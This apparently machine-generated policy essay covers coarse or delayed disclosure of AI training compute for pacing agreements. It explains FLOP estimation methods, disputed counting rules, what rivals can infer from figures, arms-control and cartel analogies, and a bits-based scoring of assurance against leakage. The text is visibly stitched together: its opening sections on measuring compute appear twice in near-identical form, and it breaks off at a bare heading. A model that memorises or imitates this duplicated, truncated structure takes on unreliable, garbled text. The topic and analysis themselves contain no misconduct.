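# Disclosing AI training compute coarsely or late: thresholds, ranges, shares, delays and industry totals

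## What a training-compute figure measures and what it tells a rival

Companies train large AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have imposed duties based on this number, and developers who want to slow down together (a policy known as pacing) could base promises on it. But the leading developers rarely publish it and treat it as a trade secret, because a competitor can use it to work out how efficient they are and what they are prioritising.

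A developer has several options between publishing everything about its training compute and publishing nothing. It can state only whether a model crossed a threshold, give a range, give percentages without a total, publish an old figure, or let someone else publish the combined total for several companies. How much each option hides, and how much it still proves, depends on what information the exact figure contains.

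### Training and its unit

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the output. Current models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

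Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, because the abbreviations look nearly the same. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the order of magnitude of a training run.

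Heim and Koessler give several reasons why regulators chose training compute. It rises with capability and cost, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

### Two ways to reach the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods. One starts from the model's design:

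C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, takes about four. In many large models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and P counts only those active parameters.

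For a hypothetical model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters, pretrained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, C is 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The invented model could have been trained on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 88 days at 40% utilisation, which also gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

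An engineer who knows the model can use the first method with only P and D, and a landlord who knows the data centre can use the second without knowing anything about the model. The second method's weak point is utilisation. If the chips in the example had run at 45% instead of 40%, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes a cruder version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and doesn't mention utilisation. Taken literally, this puts the same run at 2.3 × 10²⁶. The Forum offers it for first assessments and prefers the design-based formula where precision matters, which seems right, but an outsider who reads a bare figure can't tell which method produced it.

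### What to count

The figure of 9 × 10²⁵ operations covers pretraining alone. If reinforcement learning adds 30%, or 2.7 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.17 × 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models above 10²⁶ operations. This model exceeds that threshold only if the counting rule, the agreed definition of which operations belong to the figure, includes reinforcement learning.

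In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance concerned pretraining, and that re-measuring after every round of later training would be impractical. They also thought leaving out later training would make little difference, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That last argument is weaker now. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. These scores are not direct evidence about compute, and the 30% in the example is an assumption, but a rule that counts only pretraining now omits a good part of what makes a model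 strong.

Besides reinforcement learning, synthetic data, distillation and discarded branches are often disputed. Synthetic data is training text that a model has generated. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, often larger model, called the teacher. Discarded branches are versions that developers train for a while and then abandon. Recomputation is also disputed. It saves memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. The Forum, the Commission and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) have all proposed rules for these items, and the paper's rules are the strictest.

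| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count it, including samples thrown away, unless the data is public | Count it |
| Training the teacher model | No rule | Leave out | Count it, unless the teacher is a free, open model from someone else |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out work that helped only through lessons people learnt from it | Count them |
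| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | Count it |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Error of up to 30% of the reported estimate | Reasonable estimates, with an itemised report that an auditor can check |

The Commission's column applies to the cumulative count, which developers use to check whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes "systemic risk". For models below that level, the Commission uses a second, narrower definition, covering only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters.

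The Forum and the Commission have the better case on recomputation, at least if the figure is meant to track capability. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models, one with plenty of memory and one with little, and the second would report more operations. Full recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass for every token, or 2 × P × D operations in total, which is 3 × 10²⁵ in the example. That alone would take the pretraining run past 10²⁶ operations.

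Whether to count discarded branches is harder to decide. The Forum would exclude them, arguing that information from an abandoned branch does not go into the final model. Casper and colleagues answer that developers often train several versions with different setups and keep the best, so the rejected versions are part of how the final model was produced. They call the Forum's exclusions loopholes that could let a developer hide large parts of a project. I think most readers would side with them on deliberate selection among finished candidates and with the Forum on a branch that crashed in its second week, but no short rule cleanly separates the two.

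## What a training-compute figure measures and what it tells a rival

Companies train large AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have based duties on this number, and developers who want to slow down together (a policy known as pacing) could base promises on it. But the leading developers rarely publish it. They treat it as a trade secret because a competitor can use it to work out how efficient they are and which approaches they expect to work.

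A developer can disclose something about its training compute without publishing the exact current figure. It can state only whether a model crossed a threshold, give a range, give percentages without a total, publish an old figure, or let a third party publish the sum of several companies' figures. How much each option hides, and how much it still proves, depends on what the exact figure contains.

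### Training and its unit

A language model is a very large, structured set of numbers called parameters. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the output. Training current models involves two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says the second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

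Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, because the two abbreviations look nearly the same. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the rough size of a training run.

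Heim and Koessler argue that training compute suits regulators because it rises with capability and cost, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without learning the developer's technical secrets. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, useful for little more than deciding which models deserve a closer look.

### Two ways to reach the number

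The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods. One starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, takes about four. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them P is the number of active parameters.

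For a hypothetical model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters, pretrained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, C is 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. The invented model could have been trained on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 88 days at 40% utilisation, which also gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

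The weak point of the second method is utilisation. Had the chips in the example run at 45% instead of 40%, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes a cruder version in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. That version multiplies chip-days by peak speed and doesn't mention utilisation. Taken literally, it puts the same run at 2.3 × 10²⁶. The Forum suggests the hardware method for initial assessments and often prefers the design-based formula. That seems right, but an outsider who sees only the figure can't tell which method produced it.

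### What to count

The figure of 9 × 10²⁵ covers pretraining alone. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 30%, or 2.7 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.17 × 10²⁶. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models above 10²⁶ operations. This model exceeds that threshold only if the counting rule, the agreed definition of which operations belong to the figure, includes reinforcement learning.

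In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that the known regularities between compute and performance concerned pretraining, and that re-measuring after every round of later training would be impractical. They also thought leaving out later training would make little difference, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and, except in one small robotics model, at most 14%. That last argument is much weaker now. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A rule that counts only pretraining now misses a good part of what makes a model strong, although this evidence is about capability and not directly about compute, and the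 30% in the example is an assumption.

Other items are in dispute too. Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, often larger model, called the teacher. Discarded branches are versions of a model that developers train for a while and then abandon. Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when they are needed. The Forum and the Commission have proposed rules for these items, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the strictest.

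| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count it, including samples thrown away, unless the data is public | Count it |
| Training the teacher model | No rule | Leave out | Count it, unless the teacher is a free, open model from someone else |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out work that helped only through lessons people learnt from it | Count them |
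| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | Count it |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Error of up to 30% of the reported estimate | Reasonable estimates, with an itemised report that an auditor can check |

The Commission's column applies to the cumulative count, which developers use to check whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes "systemic risk". For models outside that class, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters.

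The Forum and the Commission have the better case on recomputation, at least if the figure is meant to track capability. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models and the one with less memory would report more operations. Full recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass for every token, or 2 × P × D. In the example that is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to bring the pretraining total above 10²⁶.

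Whether to count discarded branches is a harder question. The Forum argues for excluding them because information from an abandoned branch does not explicitly go into the final model. Casper and colleagues answer that developers often train several versions with different setups and keep whichever performs best, so the discarded versions help produce the final one. They call the Forum's exclusions loopholes that could let a developer hide large parts of a project. Their argument is convincing when a developer deliberately chooses among finished versions, but much less so for a branch that crashed in its second week, and no short rule cleanly separates the two cases.

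Their example of distillation is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The model learnt partly from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported sum left out the cost of training R1. The Commission's rule would allow the same omission in a compute figure. This could matter a good deal under a pacing agreement, because a developer could train one very large model, keep it in-house, and release smaller models distilled from it, each with a modest compute figure.

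Together, these choices can more than double the figure an honest developer reports. Suppose a tenth of the invented model's training tokens were synthetic, and the developer kept one generated token in ten. It then generated 3 × 10¹³ tokens with a model of the same size, which took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Suppose it also abandoned two branches, each a tenth as long as the pretraining run (1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP together), and used full recomputation. The figure for pretraining alone is still 9 × 10²⁵. Under the Forum's rules it is 1.17 × 10²⁶, or more if the developer chooses to include synthetic data. It is 1.47 × 10²⁶ under the Commission's rules and 1.95 × 10²⁶ under those of Casper and colleagues.

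The Commission's error margin makes the figure even less precise. The margin exists because developers often have to estimate compute before training is complete, and they must document their assumptions. But the total of 1.17 × 10²⁶ is exactly 30% more than the 9 × 10²⁵ used before reinforcement learning, so a developer that accidentally left out that entire stage would still be at the edge of the permitted error.

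### What a competitor could do with it

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test how capable it is, but they can't see how much compute its training took. Suppose a rival needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with the same test scores. If the developer discloses a figure of 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival learns that someone else reached those scores with about 40% of the compute. It doesn't learn how, but it now knows that a better method exists and has a reason to look for it. It can also rule out the explanation that the competitor simply used more compute.

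Gaps in training efficiency can be wide. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of publicly known model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They found that better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient over that period, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used about a ten-millionth of the invented model's compute and were scored on fairly easy tests, so these factors may not carry over to the largest models. Still, a rival that learned from a published compute figure that it was far behind on efficiency would have some reason to look at its data first.

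Much of the recent progress may also come from efficiency. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a comment from a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who was speaking personally and thought gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, the most valuable thing a reader can learn from an exact compute figure is the developer's efficiency, and only by comparing the figure with the model's capability. A pacing agreement based on compute alone would miss efficiency gains.

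Cost is easier to derive. The invented pretraining run used about 63 million chip-hours, which would cost $127 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or $165 million with reinforcement learning at the same rate. A developer that owns its chips would have a different cost, but even a rough estimate would be useful to a rival setting its own prices.

An exact total can also help a rival work out how compute was split between pretraining and later training. A rival with a good estimate of the model's size and training data can calculate 9 × 10²⁵ for pretraining, subtract it from the published 1.17 × 10²⁶, and attribute the remaining 2.7 × 10²⁵ to reinforcement learning. The remainder is worth knowing because much of o3's advantage came from that stage. Without such an estimate, the total is ambiguous, because a model with twice the parameters and half the tokens would have the same pretraining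 compute.

A series of figures also helps a rival predict the size of a developer's next training run. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year since 2010, so a rival that sees a figure of 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year might plan for a competitor at 4.7 × 10²⁶ next year. If the next figure is 2 × 10²⁶, the rival can infer that the competitor ran short of chips, found a method that needs less compute, or moved its money elsewhere, any of which would change the rival's own plans.

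### The developers' reasons, and how often they disclose

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The safety reason is weak for a single compute total, which doesn't show anyone how to build a model. The competitive reason has lasted. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published measurements of how well successive models predict text. Pachocki conceded that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

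Developers have an interest in exaggerating how much disclosure harms them. Pachocki's remark is a little more credible than most because he published anyway, though the remark also makes publishing look more generous. His measurements make compute figures more sensitive, even though they did not include compute, because a competitor that already knows how good OpenAI's pretraining results are needs only the compute behind them to calculate the company's efficiency.

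Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that labs rarely share this kind of data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of them about compute. Training compute was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. On the 34 indicators that cover data, compute and other inputs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 points each, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. The only one of the 34 that a large majority met was naming their compute supplier, which 9 of the 13 did.

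Transparency has also declined. In 2024 several companies disclosed their training FLOP for the first time in response to the index. One of them, AI21 Labs, reported 6 × 10²³ that year but gave no figure in 2025, even though it remained among the three most transparent companies. The average score across all topics fell from 58 to 40. The latest scores describe flagship models as of May 2025, so individual companies may have changed what they disclose since then. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to make companies more open about many of the most opaque topics.

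Outsiders mostly can't use the design-based formula either. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page for the same survey, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on basic model information, which includes model size. Without the size, P, nobody can calculate 6 × P × D. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of models with a confidence column next to the one for training compute.

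### How much is already guessable

Some observers think the secrecy protects little. Chip purchases, data-centre construction, release dates and executives' remarks are partly public, and people piece them together. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* attempts to reconstruct which OpenAI models derive from which pretrained base, information the company keeps secret.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) noted a sudden speed-up in early 2026 in the figures Pachocki had released. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw replied that public information already explained most of it. People in the field commonly believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president had described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outside estimates put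 the largest training runs at three to four months, which fitted the gap between that model and a later one. gw did not claim to be certain of this explanation, only that any alternative should have to improve on it.

This account of the timing is plausible, but gw wrote it with OpenAI's data already available, and a curve is easier to explain than to predict. Guesses of this sort about amounts remain imprecise. If a well-informed outsider believes that the invented model's pretraining used 20,000 to 40,000 chips for 70 to 110 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives a fivefold range, from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶. The outsider knows the order of magnitude but can't tell whether the developer kept a promise to stay below 10²⁶, which is well inside that range.

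A rival can probably estimate a developer's training compute more accurately than the public can. It runs similar chips, knows what utilisation to expect, buys from the same suppliers and hires engineers from competitors. The public has none of these advantages. To the extent that rivals can already make good estimates, disclosing the exact figure would harm its developer less than the developer fears, and secrecy mainly withholds the figure from people who don't train models.

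## How to score a report for assurance and leakage

A developer that wants to reassure the public or its rivals first has to decide what it is trying to prove and which facts it wants to keep secret. Readers can then judge its report on assurance and leakage. Assurance is how much the report should lower a reader's probability that the developer has broken its commitment. Leakage is how much the report narrows a rival's estimate of a figure the developer wants to keep secret.

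### The claim and the secrets

The easiest claim to state is that a training run stayed under a limit. Kaplan describes a pacing proposal from OpenAI in which each lab would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Those limits would be based on how well models predict text and on other measurements, but a compute limit could take the same form.

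Even this claim is easy to leave vague. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). "Most" leaves out an unknown number of models, and a single model over a limit would break a promise to stay under it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the statement, notes that readers also needed a separate clarification that the count included reinforcement learning.

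A claim that no large run is under way is harder to support. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive disclosed a training delay in November 2026. A statement of this kind can become false within a day, and figures for finished runs can't support it. Counting the operations performed so far doesn't help much either, because a run that began yesterday has used almost none. Counting chips works better. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, so a developer could claim that no single training job is using that many.

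A developer may also want to prove that its total effort to build stronger models isn't growing. Its overall spending won't show this, because that also pays for serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for both purposes at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. So the claim needs a definition of which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they divide their compute, but if a company's total compute is growing, the amount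 it uses to build stronger models can rise even as that work's share falls.

Developers also differ in what they want to keep secret. McCandlish accepted that publishing was a competitive disadvantage, even though the statement named no model and gave no exact figure. A developer that mainly wants to hide its efficiency has to protect the totals for models already on sale. One that mainly wants to hide its plans cares most about protecting the run in progress, and may not mind publishing last year's total.

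### Why monitoring can reveal too much

Arms control has the same difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states keep paying for arms races when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. They argue that a state could prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, so fear of secret cheating can't be the whole answer. States refuse because the inspectors would also see other things, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

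In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which a cheater forfeits on exposure, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. In the model, success becomes public at once, so λ also appears on the left. With S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, τ must be at least 0.22, so detecting one in four such attempts is enough. Monitoring has to be closer when cheating can succeed faster, and if λ doubles to 0.2, τ must be at least 0.63.

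Monitoring must also stay below the level at which it gives the watching state so much useful information that attacking or arming would serve that state better than keeping to the deal. No deal is possible if that level is lower than the one needed to deter cheating.

Iraq in the 1990s is one of their cases. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that also ran his personal security. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents at the time. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections at just those places, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

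The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles went better. Early American proposals for inspections anywhere at any time failed because each side feared spying at its missile factories. The later version allowed access to one production site and included a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. The negotiators accepted this arrangement knowing that some violations could escape detection. Like the sensor, a threshold report on training compute shows whether a limit was passed without revealing the exact amount used.

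### From states to companies

Much of this applies to AI developers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that AI treaties will share several problems with nuclear ones, including the need to restrict companies and to protect sensitive information. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two sides that can both arm and reach the same main results. This version is closer to the position of rival developers.

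They expect the trade-off to be severe when the restricted activity looks like a permitted one and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both conditions apply to training compute. The same chips train models and serve customers, and an inspector who reads the raw logs to confirm a total may also see model sizes, data sources and failed experiments.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a possible race between states to build superintelligence, is more hopeful. It argues that such a project would need the very largest data centres, which other states could tell apart from civilian AI work. In a footnote it concedes that much smaller training runs could change this. McCandlish's statement suggests they might, since some of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of capabilities. backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring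 compute. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that it depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. That seems the right question, but nobody outside the labs can answer it yet.

In other respects, companies face an easier problem than states. A developer that reveals too much may lose some of its lead, whereas a state may lose a war. Companies in one country also share a legal system, so a court can punish an auditor who leaks or an executive who lies. Coe and Vaynman say a third-party monitor could in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both sides trust it. States have some reason for distrust, since the United States reportedly penetrated the inspection body in Iraq. Companies have used such monitors even while breaking the law. *Information exchange in cartels* mentions that the Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand audited sales figures for a price-fixing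 cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive.

Cartels also show that leakage can harm the agreement itself, as well as the company that discloses. Several European cartels shared only industry-wide totals, although detailed figures would have made cheating easier to spot. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain this by noting that detailed figures also help a member work out when cheating would be most profitable. In their model, each company promises to stay out of the others' home markets, and a company that learns demand is strong in one of those markets knows when to invade. Similarly, a developer that knows its rivals' exact compute totals can better estimate how large a secret run it would need to overtake them.

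The cartel result assumes that a company notices at once when a competitor enters its home market, so detailed figures add nothing to detection. That assumption doesn't hold for compute, because nobody outside a developer can be sure of noticing a secret training run. The cartel evidence therefore supports hiding only what a checker doesn't need.

### Four developers and a limit

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have agreed to keep every training run at or below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Their largest runs took 3 × 10²⁶, 2 × 10²⁶, 4 × 10²⁶ and 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so all four have kept the agreement, but their rivals and the public don't know this. Before any report, a reader believes only that each figure lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, with every value equally likely on a log scale, so a figure between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is as likely as one between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷.

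The range covers two orders of magnitude, from 25 to 27 on the log scale, and the limit is at 26.7. The reader's starting probability that a given developer has broken the limit is therefore

(27 − 26.7) / (27 − 25) = 0.15

All of this assumes a single counting rule. C is closest to the limit. Suppose it had counted its compute under the Frontier Model Forum's rules, and had the same proportions of synthetic data, abandoned branches and recomputation as the hypothetical model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining. Its run would come to just over 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the European Commission's rules and 6.7 × 10²⁶ under those of Casper and colleagues. These totals would put C over the agreement's limit, although its computation would be the same.

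### Measuring leakage in bits

The standard unit of information is the bit, which is the amount a reader gains from a yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely. If a report sorts every possible figure into one of several answers, its expected leakage is

L = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the reader gave to answer i beforehand. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, traces this measure, called mutual information, back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s.

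For a report of whether the run was above or below the limit, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85, so L is about 0.6 bits. If the threshold is 10²⁶ instead, the two answers are equally likely and L is 1 bit. A range report with intervals half an order of magnitude wide has four equally likely answers, so L is 2 bits. A figure accurate to 10% either way leaves a span whose top is 1.1/0.9 times its bottom, which is 0.087 on the log scale. The reader's original range holds about 23 such spans, so L is log₂ 23, or about 4.5 bits.

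These are averages, and a particular answer can leak much more or much less. An answer leaks −log₂ of its prior probability, in bits. "Below the limit" was 85% likely, so it leaks only 0.23 bits, while "above the limit" leaks 2.7. All four developers in the example would answer "below the limit". A violator would leak more by answering truthfully, which gives it another reason to lie.

Answers that surprise people leak more. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish's statement mentioned neither parameters nor chips, but Nesov revised estimates of both within a day. The thread started by backslashN shows that Nesov cut the estimate of the models' active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion, and the estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. These numbers are one outsider's guesses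 and also depend on assumptions about profit margins and number formats.

### Where to draw the line

Assurance is the reader's probability of a breach before the report minus the probability after it. The table gives the probability after each report, for a reader who believes the report.

| Report | Expected leakage | A (3 × 10²⁶) | B (2 × 10²⁶) | C (4 × 10²⁶) | D (0.6 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
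| None | 0 bits | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Above or below 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Above or below 10²⁶ | 1 bit | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Half-order-of-magnitude ranges | 2 bits | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Figure accurate to 10% | 4.5 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A line at the limit leaks the least and clears everyone. With a line at 10²⁶, A, B and C truthfully answer "above", which doubles the chance that each has broken the limit from 15% to 30%. Their assurance is minus 15 points, so they would have been better off not reporting.

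The range report leaks more than three times as much as the report at the limit, and C fares worst under it. C's figure falls in the top range, from 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and the limit lies inside that range. Although C kept its promise and gave a fairly precise answer, a reader should now think it more likely than not that C cheated. The position of the boundaries matters more than their number. Moving one boundary to 5 × 10²⁶ would clear C without making the ranges any finer.

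A well-placed boundary separates developers that kept the limit from those that broke it, but no choice of boundaries can reassure readers about every possible developer. Averaged over all the figures the reader thought possible, a truthful report leaves the reader's estimate of the chance of a breach unchanged. For example, if the reader starts at 15% and the report is equally likely to move that to 30% or to zero, the average is still 15%.

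### Allowing for lies

The zeros in the table depend on the developer telling the truth. Let q be the probability that a developer that has broken the limit would get away with a false "below", and suppose that compliant developers always report "below" and nobody wrongly accuses them. The chance of a breach that remains after an unchallenged "below" is

0.15q / (0.15q + 0.85)

For example, suppose 150 of 1,000 developers have broken the limit and 850 have kept it. If q is 0.1, 15 of the violators report "below" and escape detection, and all 850 developers that kept the limit also report "below". A reader who sees one of these 865 reports should put the chance of a breach at 15/865, or 1.7%.

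| q | Remaining chance of a breach | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 8% | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 13 points |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 15 points |

If nobody can catch a lie, q is 1 and the report gives no assurance, even if it states an exact figure. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP can write 4.0 × 10²⁶ as easily as "below". Publishing more digits leaks 4.5 bits and gains the developer nothing unless the digits make a lie easier to catch. Sometimes they do, because outsiders can compare an exact figure with what they know about chips and electricity. But an auditor can also lower q without the developer publishing anything more.

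The formula probably understates the value of checking because it holds the starting 15% fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring mainly serves to deter cheating, and a developer that expects to get caught is less likely to start an oversized run. A lower q should therefore also reduce the 15%.

### How much assurance is enough

The answer depends on what a developer loses by holding back while a rival cheats. *The Manhattan Trap* gives illustrative payoffs for two states. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice unless the chance that the other side is racing exceeds 89%. At the starting chance of 15%, a state would therefore do better to hold back even without a report.

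That tolerance comes from the low payoff for racing alone. The paper assumes that a race to superintelligence would be terrible even for the winner, but a company that trains a somewhat larger model while its competitors wait may benefit greatly. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 9.9, a developer should hold back only if it puts the chance of a breach below 9%. The starting 15% is then too high, and a report with q = 0.5 only just brings it low enough. If the payoff exceeds 10, no amount of assurance about the rival is enough, and the agreement needs penalties for developers who get caught.

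More rivals make this harder. If A's three rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one has broken the limit is 39% without any reports. That chance falls to 5% if each rival gives a report with q = 0.1.

### Invented odds and unequal bits

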